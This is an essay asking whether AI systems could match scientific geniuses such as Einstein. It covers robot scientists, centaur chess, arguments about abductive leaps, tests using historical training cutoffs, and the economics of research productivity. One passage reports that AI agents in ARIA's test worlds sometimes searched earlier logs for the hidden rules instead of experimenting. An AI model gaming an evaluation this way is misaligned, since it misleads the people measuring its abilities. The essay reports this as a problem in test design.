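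A single computer playing one practice game a second can play 86,400 a day, while King's group designed the whole of Genesis for 1,000 experimental cycles. Biological results are also harder to interpret. The result of a chess game is certain, but all 11 of Adam's tests on the gene BCY1 supported a conclusion that was probably wrong.

King and Zenil argue that science suits AI because it is abstract, its problems are limited in scope, and nature is honest. A robot in a laboratory does not face an opponent trying to mislead it, as it might in business or war. That is an advantage, but experimental results can still be ambiguous, as the BCY1 results were.

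Mathematics shares most of the features that made chess easy to automate, and AI has advanced furthest there. In 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while only three of nine predictions about yeast from King's group succeeded. The comparison therefore seems to hold best where a computer can check the answer. Even in mathematics it is incomplete, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving.

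### Finding the problem

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, two Harvard psychologists, Battleday and Gershman (2024), say they think the biggest difference between chess and science is that a chess player never has to decide what the aim is. They call finding the best answer the "easy problem" once someone has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way to measure errors, though it can take a great deal of work. The "hard problem" is working out what a theory should explain and what constraints it should satisfy. They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

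One of their examples is STAHLp, a 1986 program that "discovered" oxygen. Its builders gave it two eighteenth-century beliefs:

1. Mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a supposed inflammable substance.
2. Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Together these imply that the calx contains itself and two other things, which is a contradiction. STAHLp resolved it with the change that would least affect its other statements, adding oxygen to the first statement. But most chemists in continental Europe at the time did not think that air could combine chemically with anything, and many people believed that substances could vanish. Antoine Lavoisier had to abandon both ideas before he could treat reactions as equations that must balance, an approach that STAHLp's builders had already put into the program.

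AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of AlphaFold, is a more useful program with a similar history. Biologists had wanted to know how a chain of amino acids moves as it folds. The developers chose to predict only the final shape, for which they had plenty of data and a suitable kind of neural network. The program cut the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made the predictions precise enough for biologists to use. Much of this success depended on people's decision to change the problem.

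Battleday and Gershman think ordinary research involves the hard problem too, so it does not help here to point out, as King does, that few human scientists are revolutionaries either. Every new doctoral student has to find a topic without a catalogue of well-defined problems to choose from.

Still, the two kinds of problem are harder to separate than the names suggest. Anyone trying to prove a difficult theorem has to invent smaller problems along the way, and Claude partly did this when it suggested a substitute for repeated zeros in the Riemann proof. Sakana's AI Scientist even proposes its own research ideas, though within a narrow field and with modest results. Battleday and Gershman's claim in August 2024 that only people could solve the hard problem now looks too absolute. But the famous results of 2026 all answer questions that people had asked. It will be harder for machines to train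 themselves to ask good questions than to play good chess, because it may take decades to learn whether a question was good.

### Does science need general intelligence?

Many researchers once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. According to King and Zenil, this belief was the main reason for studying computer chess. It turned out to be wrong, since Deep Blue beat the champion but could do nothing intelligent except play chess.

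In the Robohub interview, King said he did not know whether a machine could likewise be a genius at physics while knowing nothing about poetry or history. His interviewer suspected it could not, because everything is so interlinked. King replied that people used to think the same about chess, so human intuition about such matters is not very good. He and Zenil are nevertheless sure that a machine doing Nobel-quality research would have to be much more general than one that plays chess.

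The history of chess is a good reason to distrust confident claims that science needs general intelligence, but it also weakens King's analogy. If a machine can master chess without broad understanding, its mastery tells us little about tasks that do require it. Whether science needs general intelligence may matter less than it used to, because Claude is a general-purpose language model rather than a machine built for number theory. Its success does not show that mathematics requires breadth, but researchers no longer have to rely on a narrow machine.

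### Do people still help a chess program?

King and colleagues hoped in 2018 that people and robot scientists would do better science together, because "human/computer teams still play better chess" than either alone. Players call such teams "centaurs". Eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently won them, although the programs were already superhuman.

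The evidence from individual moves is more mixed. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge games from those years. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choices, but did slightly worse than programs on two measures of how serious their errors were.

By 2014 the advantage was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the score after 18 of the 29 rounds of a tournament that Nickel directed. In 96 games against programs, centaurs had 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. That is 56% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. Centaurs moved first in 54 of the games, and correcting for this reduces their score to about 54%. People helped by planning the opening, managing the clock and comparing the advice of several engines, but they also made mistakes that a program would not have. Some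 centaurs used several computers, so not all of their advantage came from the human.

After another tournament in 2017, one player wrote in the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC* that centaurs were still better but the difference had become negligible. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that engines have been too strong for centaurs "for years now", and that a program can now choose between different chess systems.

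People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes games he won by finding moves that the engines of the time missed. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error. He blames the rarity of wins on the latest neural-network engines. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in a draw.

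The 2018 claim was therefore defensible for slow chess but already doubtful for faster games, and there is no good evidence for it now. But centaurs were still ahead in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, so a machine that beats the best person does not immediately make people useless. In *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern predicts that no useful human–machine combination will last more than ten years. A commenter replies that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to other work.

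The drawn games support that reply. If a program already plays well enough to draw with any opponent, no partner can improve its results much. Science has no known equivalent of a perfect game, so a human partner might remain useful for longer than in chess.

### Mixed teams in science

Scientists who work with AI may also find it hard to know when to overrule it. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this problem by pairing Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. Playing alone against a third program, Maia scored 40% and an equally matched version of Leela scored 35%. The pair scored 54% when the manager had learned whose move to choose in which positions.

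When Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela stronger, the gain shrank and, in the two most unequal teams, disappeared. A manager that could simulate the opponent's replies did much better than Leela alone, which suggests that Maia still found some valuable moves. But some of that gain probably came from the manager's foresight, and without it the manager could not pick out Maia's few good moves.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. MIT Sloan describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, though teams tended to gain where people were better than the AI. This is compatible with King's remark that a human with AI is better than a human alone because, as Ciancarini and Pareschi point out, helping a person is not the same as outperforming the machine.

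Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the data and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no feedback on whether answers were right. Teams did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, and about 0.3 better when they got both, though the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes no gain. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

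If feedback makes the difference, mixed teams should do best in fields like mathematics, where a proof checker can quickly show a researcher which of the AI's ideas were wrong. A biologist may wait months to find out, and so will have far fewer chances to learn when to trust the AI.

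## Could a machine make a leap like Einstein's?

Unlike a chess player, who works within fixed rules, Einstein had to change the rules of physics. Some critics accept that machines can do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles within a framework, but deny that they will ever replace the framework. If the critics are right, machines could outproduce human scientists without ever reaching the top of King's continuum.

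The ether is an example of the difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887, many physicists, including Michelson, assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein instead abandoned both the ether and absolute time. Both ideas fit the 1887 result, so a machine that judged theories only by that measurement would have had no reason to prefer Einstein's.

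King and colleagues reply that few people do revolutionary science either. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that a robot can be a scientist at all, because the same standard would exclude most human scientists. But it does little to support King's forecast, because he expects machines to match the few people who do revolutionary science. The critics still need to explain why machines would never get beyond normal science.

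### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concluded that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, even with the knowledge available to Einstein. The title refers to a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a scientist jumping from experience to axioms, using logic to derive consequences, and comparing those consequences with experience.

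Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Adam's work on yeast provides simple examples.

| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Yeast needs tryptophan, and this strain cannot make it, so it will not grow |
| Induction | Many cases and results | A rule | Strain after strain that cannot make tryptophan fails to grow, so yeast needs tryptophan |
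| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | Yeast needs tryptophan, and this strain is not growing, so perhaps it cannot make tryptophan |

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive leap that a new theory requires. Adam could already perform abduction, but only to infer new cases under rules its builders had supplied, whereas Einstein invented a new rule.

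Zahavy first argues that nobody could have reached general relativity by induction from the data of the time. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates at the rate

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

Here g is the strength of gravity, m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on the body, and m_i measures how hard the body is to accelerate. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, so Newton's theory correctly predicted that all bodies fall alike. Its one known failure concerned Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than the theory predicts. The discrepancy is 43 arcseconds a century, or about one 12-millionth of a full circle per orbit, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

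Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it only draws consequences from existing premises. But Zahavy concedes that AI could do much of the remaining work. He thinks it could plausibly have spotted the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, and could have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might also have saved Einstein some time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right way to describe the curvature of spacetime, but they lost two years by abandoning it because they wrongly believed that it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity.

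That leaves the assumptions themselves, above all the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which explained why the two masses are equal.

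According to Zahavy, Einstein could take this step because he could imagine the physical sensations, while a language model has only the words for them. Zahavy therefore calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap. He proposes connecting AI to a "world model", a realistic simulation in which it can act and see what happens. A program that makes videos of falling lifts would not be enough, because the AI must be able to cut the cable itself.

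### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if Zahavy is right about how Einstein thought, he has not shown that this is the only way to reach a new axiom. Several replies published in August 2026 look for other ways.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so his derivation shows only that a later scientist could have found general relativity without imagining a falling lift.

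Balani and Panda's own example is more telling. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in separate units of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics treated energy as continuous, and it implied that a hot body should radiate an infinite amount. Planck already had a formula that fitted the measurements and was trying to explain why it worked. He made his assumption in order to count the ways of sharing out energy, and at first regarded it as a mathematical device. Nothing in this required him to imagine a bodily sensation, yet it began quantum theory.

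Balani and Panda still think that language models lack a physical penalty for errors, which they argue a system needs before it will abandon a basic rule. A language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. Their argument is unconvincing, because Planck incurred no physical penalty from an infinite quantity in an equation either. More worryingly, they cite a test in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) answered every question correctly on familiar physics tasks but only 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its output barely changed. If a model's uncertainty doesn't rise on problems it can't solve, it may fail to detect that a theory needs replacing. An experiment could show that the theory is wrong, though, which is one reason King wants language models connected to laboratories.

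Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes a case in which an AI model may have made an abductive leap. Given a diagram from research on the lasting distortions that gravitational waves leave in space, the model proposed that the underlying equations were equivalent to those astronomers use to map mass from the bending of light, and then verified this. Einstein's equivalence principle also equated two things that had seemed different. One genuine example is enough to refute the claim that such leaps are impossible without a body, though Farmer does not claim that this episode shows general creativity. The example is open to dispute because the model connected two existing sets of equations and did not propose a new law.

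Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested a smaller part of the leap on 14 models. Each puzzle gave part of a mathematical structure, which the model had to complete under rules that excluded the most natural answer. In the simplest puzzle, the natural answer is a hidden set with one member, but the rules require an operation that leaves one member fixed and swaps others, so the set needs three. Across 13,300 answers under such rules, the models gave the excluded answer once. Many answers were wrong in other ways, but three of the models together solved 159 of 162 problems in one group. Without the rules, the same three models nearly always gave the natural answer.

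These models can therefore abandon a default when somebody tells them what is wrong with it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and the form of the answer. Einstein had to work out for himself which assumption to give up.

Zahavy anticipates another objection, that a machine might look for simpler theories as well as smaller errors. It could treat the exact equality of two kinds of mass as a clue, because this is a strange coincidence in Newton's theory even though it causes no wrong predictions. Zahavy replies that Einstein's theory became more complicated before it became simpler, so a machine seeking simplicity would have added a planet instead. That would stop a search that requires improvement at every step, but not necessarily one that sometimes pursues unpromising ideas, as Google's Empirical Research Assistant does when it returns to neglected versions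 of a program.

"Structurally incapable" is therefore too strong. Zahavy has identified something language models have not clearly done, but he has not shown that they can't do it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) likewise describes the limit as debated, because laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. Those successes do not refute Zahavy, since a hypothesis can be new and correct without replacing a framework. Even if he is right about language models, King's forecast could still be true, because King also doubts that language models alone will be enough, and the remedy Zahavy proposes is itself a machine.

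### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. He meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed a more general test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

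The choice of 1911 makes the test less suitable for Zahavy's question. Einstein had the idea of equivalence in 1907 and included it in a review article he was writing that year, so a model that knew only what was known in 1911 would start with the premise that Zahavy considers hardest to reach. It would still have to think of gravity as the curvature of spacetime, which Einstein did in 1912.

A second version of the test avoids this problem. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses a cut-off of 1901, with special relativity as the target. The training data would include Michelson and Morley's result and Lorentz's attempt to save the ether, but nothing Einstein wrote in 1905. The commentary predicts that the model would fail. It could detect the contradiction and generate many explanations, but it would judge their plausibility by the old texts, and so search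 for a solution within the old framework. It would also have no way to recognise the one strange idea worth years of work, and no curiosity to drive it.

These predictions about what might go wrong are reasonable, but Einstein also learned his physics from old texts. Anyone who thinks a machine can't escape a framework because it learned from it has to explain how Einstein did.

### Models trained on old texts

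Several groups have tried versions of the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described physical observations to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal (the photoelectric effect), and looked for signs of quantum theory or relativity in its answers. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment with the lift.

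张 reports that the model occasionally produced something interesting. When given the photoelectric effect, it produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it did not develop this idea, and most of its attempts failed. Its answers usually imitated the language of old physics books without capturing how the phenomena were connected. Even a better answer about the lift would have been weak evidence of a leap, because Hla had supplied the image that led Einstein to his idea.

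The model was also tiny. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it had 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to

parameters × tokens

so a model with a trillion parameters that learned from 10 trillion tokens would take about 140,000 times as much. Many abilities of the largest models are missing from models of Hla's size, whatever the date of their training text. If a model could not solve ordinary problems from an 1890s physics course, its failure to discover relativity would reveal nothing about the difficulty of scientific revolutions.

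Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes Talkie-1930, a larger model built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on English texts published before 1931. Relativity and the main ideas of quantum mechanics were already in print by then, so the three wanted to see whether the model could anticipate later discoveries.

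Researchers found that a language model meant to be trained only on text from before a cut-off date could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later facts had leaked into its training text because historical archives contain wrong dates and digitisation can mix newer material with old. Such leaks can make a model seem to predict things it has already been trained on. It is just as easy to underestimate a model, since one trained only on English texts would miss many of the papers that Einstein and his contemporaries wrote in German.

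Making such models much larger will be difficult because the supply of text from the period is limited, even if researchers digitise more old books. If they asked a modern model to write extra training text in an old style, its knowledge of modern physics could leak into that text. So the experiments have shown that the test is hard to run, but they have so far revealed little about whether the largest models would pass it.

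### Predicting orbits without a law

In an experiment presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided the problem of old texts by using simulated data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned to predict where the planets would go next.

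They then asked whether it had learned the law behind the orbits. Newton's law is

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of forces, had it predict others, and used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter everywhere. Instead, the formula made no physical sense and changed from one group of simulated systems to another.

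A model can predict orbits without having learned this law because orbits follow regular patterns. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Like Kepler, the model described orbits without explaining them, but it found nothing as general as his third law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as concluding that, even in basic mechanics, "there seems to be a long way to go".

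The group also tried three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each a few values of the force without saying what the numbers represented. None could work out the rest, although all three had learned about Newton's law in training. Newer models have since replaced these three, so current AI may not fail in the same way.

The main result is still a useful warning that accurate prediction is not evidence of understanding. But it does not show that machines cannot find laws, because the orbital model was trained only to predict the next position. BACON did find a law, because its builders had programmed it to look for simple formulas. According to 张, Mullainathan himself thinks researchers should judge AI scientists by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as their accuracy.

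Mullainathan considers the refutation of Erdős's conjecture a conceptual advance, even though he had helped to produce some of the best evidence that such models lack deep understanding. The two results are compatible because a small network that predicts orbits and a large model that works on proofs are trained differently and for different purposes.

Mullainathan did not consider the refutation an Einstein-like breakthrough, because it combined existing ideas. But Einstein also combined existing ideas, including Bernhard Riemann's geometry, Ernst Mach's doubts about absolute motion and the long-known equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Einstein's combination contradicted a basic assumption of physics, whereas the AI's proof contradicted only a conjecture and left the axioms of mathematics unchanged.

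### What a fair test would need

A fair version of the historical test would need a model good enough at the physics of its time for failure to be informative. To check this, researchers could first give it problems that physicists had solved before the cut-off, with the solutions removed from its training data. They could also train an otherwise similar model on modern text, as Levine and his colleagues did with a "modern twin" of Talkie-1930. If both models failed at physics, the cut-off would not explain the failure.

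The instructions would matter as much as the data. Asking for a theory in which acceleration and gravity are equivalent would give away the leap, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would give away the problem. In a strict test, researchers would give the model the literature and ask what is wrong with it. They would also have to limit the number of answers. If the model wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the one that resembled Einstein's, the physicist would have done part of the work using hindsight. The model should have to choose its best theory and describe how to test it.

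For general relativity, the answers are easy to check. The theory should account for the extra 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's perihelion shifts, which Newtonian gravity doesn't explain. It should also predict that light grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure Einstein published in 1911, before he had the full theory. A model that derived both numbers from a few general assumptions would be remarkable, even if its mathematics looked nothing like Einstein's.

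Failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and did not find general relativity. A machine that failed would fall short of Einstein but might still be better than most physicists of the time.

Other researchers disguise the discovery without limiting the model's knowledge to the past. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their fields' technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to reproduce an answer from its training data, but a model trained on accounts of the original discovery may still identify it.

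Invented worlds make safer tests, because no textbook describes their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) and ARIA's *can an ai scientist really discover knowledge* both use them. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, built virtual environments whose physics, chemistry and biology follow unfamiliar laws. An AI system has to use simulated instruments, form hypotheses and choose experiments. What it has learned about the real world may mislead it, so it has to give up a framework that normally works. But somebody wrote the hidden laws, so success would show that the system can find an unfamiliar rule, not that it can invent a concept nobody has thought of.

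The rules can leak even there. ARIA (2026) reported that when old logs or shared folders were visible in early runs, the AI agents sometimes searched previous attempts for the rules instead of experimenting.

A new theory of the real world would avoid the problem of leaked answers. If a machine proposed one, and experiments confirmed predictions that surprised physicists, it would not matter what the machine had read. But confirmation can take a long time, as with the Higgs particle, which took about half a century.

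## Would machines escape what slows human science?

Even a machine that could match Einstein's leap would study the same world as human scientists, so whatever has slowed them might slow it too. Clancy leaves open whether research productivity has fallen because each further discovery is harder or because of the way people organise research. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* raises the second possibility, that people have become worse at finding ideas. King's forecast depends on the answer, because a machine without human weaknesses would still be limited by a shortage of things to discover.

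Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, thinks the weaknesses that slow science are largely human. In *A golden age of science is coming* (29 October 2026), he argues that AI removes several of the limits that have held scientists back.

### More to learn

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones named one of those limits the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scientists can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or specialise, which makes them depend on collaborators. If training ends at 30 instead of 25, a research career that lasts until 65 shrinks from 40 years to 35, a loss of one eighth.

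Jones found in patent records that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn. This is good evidence that researchers have had to adapt to a growing body of knowledge, but it doesn't show how much the adaptation has slowed progress.

Machines escape most of this burden. A company trains a language model once and can then run as many copies as it can afford, so a thousand AI researchers need no more training than one. In the interview that Robohub reprinted, King said AI systems "have read every paper in the world 1000 times". That is an exaggeration, but no person can read all the papers in even one large field.

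Some knowledge isn't in papers, though. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), models lack the practical skill scientists use to get a cell line to grow. Scientists have started to write such know-how into instruction files for AI agents, but they can include only what they can put into words.

The burden also still falls on people who want to use what a machine has found. Thang Luong, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on mathematics, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, because a computer can check it but nobody yet understands it.

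### Older scientists

Longer training also means scientists do their work at an older age, and they may become less original as they age. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans argued this in *Science* in 2026, in the paper that Larrègue and Gingras criticised. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper that ranked among the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field.

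Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, calls this a "nostalgia effect". Evans thinks it is social as well as biological. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, he compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits.

The result depends partly on the disruption index, which may reflect citation habits more than originality. Cui and colleagues also compared the United States with the United Kingdom after American universities lost the power in 1994 to impose a retirement age. They concluded that American scientists began to cite older work because senior researchers stayed in their jobs. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. They also found that references had been getting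 older in both countries over a much longer period, which makes the American retirement law a weak explanation for the trend.

Earlier studies disagree about whether older scientists keep up with new research. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that from the age of 41, professors cite older and older work. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior authors cite more of the old foundational works but generally do not fall behind their juniors.

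Yu, Marschke and colleagues offer an explanation for such conflicts. In 5.6 million biomedical papers published over three decades, they found that the quality of a scientist's work declines throughout their career, but that more able scientists keep publishing for longer. For example, if half of all young scientists write papers worth 10 points and the other half write papers worth 6, the average is 8. If everyone's papers later lose a point and the weaker half stops publishing, the average rises to 9, even though each scientist's work has got worse.

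An AI model doesn't have a reputation to defend, and its owners can replace it within months. It may still favour established ideas, because it learns from text that mostly describes them, and its successor will learn from much the same text. Machines therefore escape biological ageing more clearly than they escape a bias towards old ideas. Senior scientists may also still decide which of the machines' proposals to fund.

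### More researchers, less ability

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute part of the fall in research productivity to the growth of the profession. Researchers' share of the American workforce has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research joined first, later recruits lowered the average ability of researchers.

Nobody tested researchers' ability in 1960 and again in 2017, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession were less able than its average member. Ekerdt and Wu used a model that combined this evidence with the expansion of college education and the widening spread of pay, and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The published version, which Smith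 quotes, gives a range of 37% to 53%.

"Ability" here means productive capacity as reflected in pay, so these figures don't mean that researchers are half as intelligent as they used to be. The estimate for the decades before the surveys began in the 1990s also relies heavily on an assumption about how ability is distributed. Ekerdt and Wu cite more direct evidence from Denmark, where a study found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a policy introduced in 2002 increased their numbers.

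Halving researchers' average ability would halve research productivity, while Bloom and colleagues measured a 41-fold fall for the US economy over a longer period. But the decline in ability makes a large difference to forecasts because it stops once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising.

For example, suppose the number of researchers grows by 2.6% a year, their average ability falls by 1.2% a year, and technology improves by 1% a year. If we count only the number of researchers, each 1% of progress takes 2.6% more research. After allowing for ability, research input grows by only 1.4% a year, so each 1% of progress takes 1.4% more. A future rise in the number of equally able researchers would therefore sustain nearly twice as much progress as we would predict from the simple count. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that their correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

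Copies of an AI model are equally able whether there are ten of them or ten million, so this limit doesn't apply to them. This is Smith's first argument, and he adds that low birth rates were about to make human researchers even scarcer. But identical copies are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, and 10,000 agents that propose the same hypothesis have contributed only one idea. Developers can vary the agents' instructions or mix different models, but doubling the number of agents may still produce far less than double the discoveries.

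### Rewards for safe work

Scientists may also avoid ambitious projects because their careers reward safer ones. In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020), Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen blame the use of citations to judge scientists. A paper that adds to a popular subject has many potential readers, but an early paper on an undeveloped idea has few, and the idea may well fail. If nobody takes that risk, later scientists will have fewer new ideas to turn into breakthroughs. Their argument rests on a model of how ideas develop, so it explains how incentives could slow science but does not establish how much they have.

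Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso provided better evidence in 2011 that incentives matter. They studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives researchers considerable freedom. These biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants. However, the institute is good at choosing scientists, and the comparison can't completely rule that out as the reason.

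Cautious funders have held back robot scientists too. King said in the interview that after the financial crisis, British research councils concentrated on work that would soon help the country financially, and that his group could not get funding for many years. Funders still prefer practical work on human cells to the basic questions about yeast that Genesis is meant to answer.

A machine doesn't need to seek promotion, but its computing still needs funding. Huxiu's *AI for Science爆发* (2026) summarises an interview with Cao Yuan, a former Google DeepMind scientist who co-founded a company that applies AI to science. It reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all work on AI for science but give higher priority to programming, commercial products and model size. Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks with a clear score, which may make the models best at questions with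 quick answers.

Google DeepMind describes a related difficulty in designing the agents. Agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. But a company can change an agent's settings in an afternoon, whereas a profession may take decades to change how it awards jobs and grants. Machines could therefore escape the incentives that favour safe work, but only if their owners want them to.

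### Discoveries that people have already made

Machines cannot escape the last cause, that people made the easiest discoveries first. Samuel Arbesman tested this idea in 2011 with records of mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets, and found that discoveries had become harder at a roughly exponential rate. Astronomers, for example, found the largest minor planets first and needed better telescopes for the rest. These examples fit the idea unusually well because each concerns one kind of object with a limited supply of easy cases. When the easy cases run out, scientists can also start looking for something else.

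Earlier discoveries also give later researchers theories and instruments to work with. The exponent b in the growth equation measures how these two effects balance, and a value above 1 means each researcher adds less to technology even in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues estimated b at 3.1 for the US economy in their 2020 paper, slightly below the 3.4 in their 2017 working paper. Dividing 3.1 by 1.85, as a rough correction for falling ability, gives about 1.7, which is still above 1.

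But b was estimated from human researchers, so it may also include the effects of longer training, ageing and poor incentives. A machine that avoided those problems might face a lower b. Nobody can say how much lower, because there is no long record of research by machines alone.

If Simonton is right that the foundations of the natural sciences are complete, no machine can be a scientific genius in his sense, because it will have no discipline to found or overturn. A machine might be more intelligent than Newton and still have nothing left to discover that is as important as what he found. This would rule out the most demanding version of King's forecast, though machines could still overtake every living scientist.

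A machine that can search millions of measurements might find a basic phenomenon that scientists have overlooked, though Simonton finds it hard to imagine one. Such a machine would help less with string theory, because there is no practical way to test the theory directly.

### A million new researchers

Progress can speed up even if discoveries keep getting harder, as long as research effort grows fast enough. In the growth equation, the sustainable growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by b. If b is 3, effort must rise by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year, which doubles it about every 70 years. If AI made effort rise by 30% a year, that would sustain growth of 10% a year, and technology would double about every seven years.

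Effort would have to keep rising at that rate, doubling every 2.6 years or so. A single large increase achieves less than one might expect. If effort jumps and then goes back to growing at its old rate, technology eventually reaches a level higher than it otherwise would have by a factor of

(increase in effort)^(1/b)

With b at 3, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes technology 10 times as advanced (1000^(1/3) = 10), and a millionfold increase makes it 100 times as advanced. Progress would be extremely fast at first, then slow to its former rate. The million robot scientists King imagines could transform the world without making rapid growth permanent.

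These calculations all assume that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one and has whatever equipment the work requires, but a data centre full of language models mainly supplies thinking.

### Waiting for experiments

Suppose experiments take a share e of a project's time and thinking takes the rest. If AI makes the thinking k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

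1 / (e + (1 − e) / k)

However large k becomes, this factor can't exceed 1/e.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times faster overall | 10 times faster overall |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |

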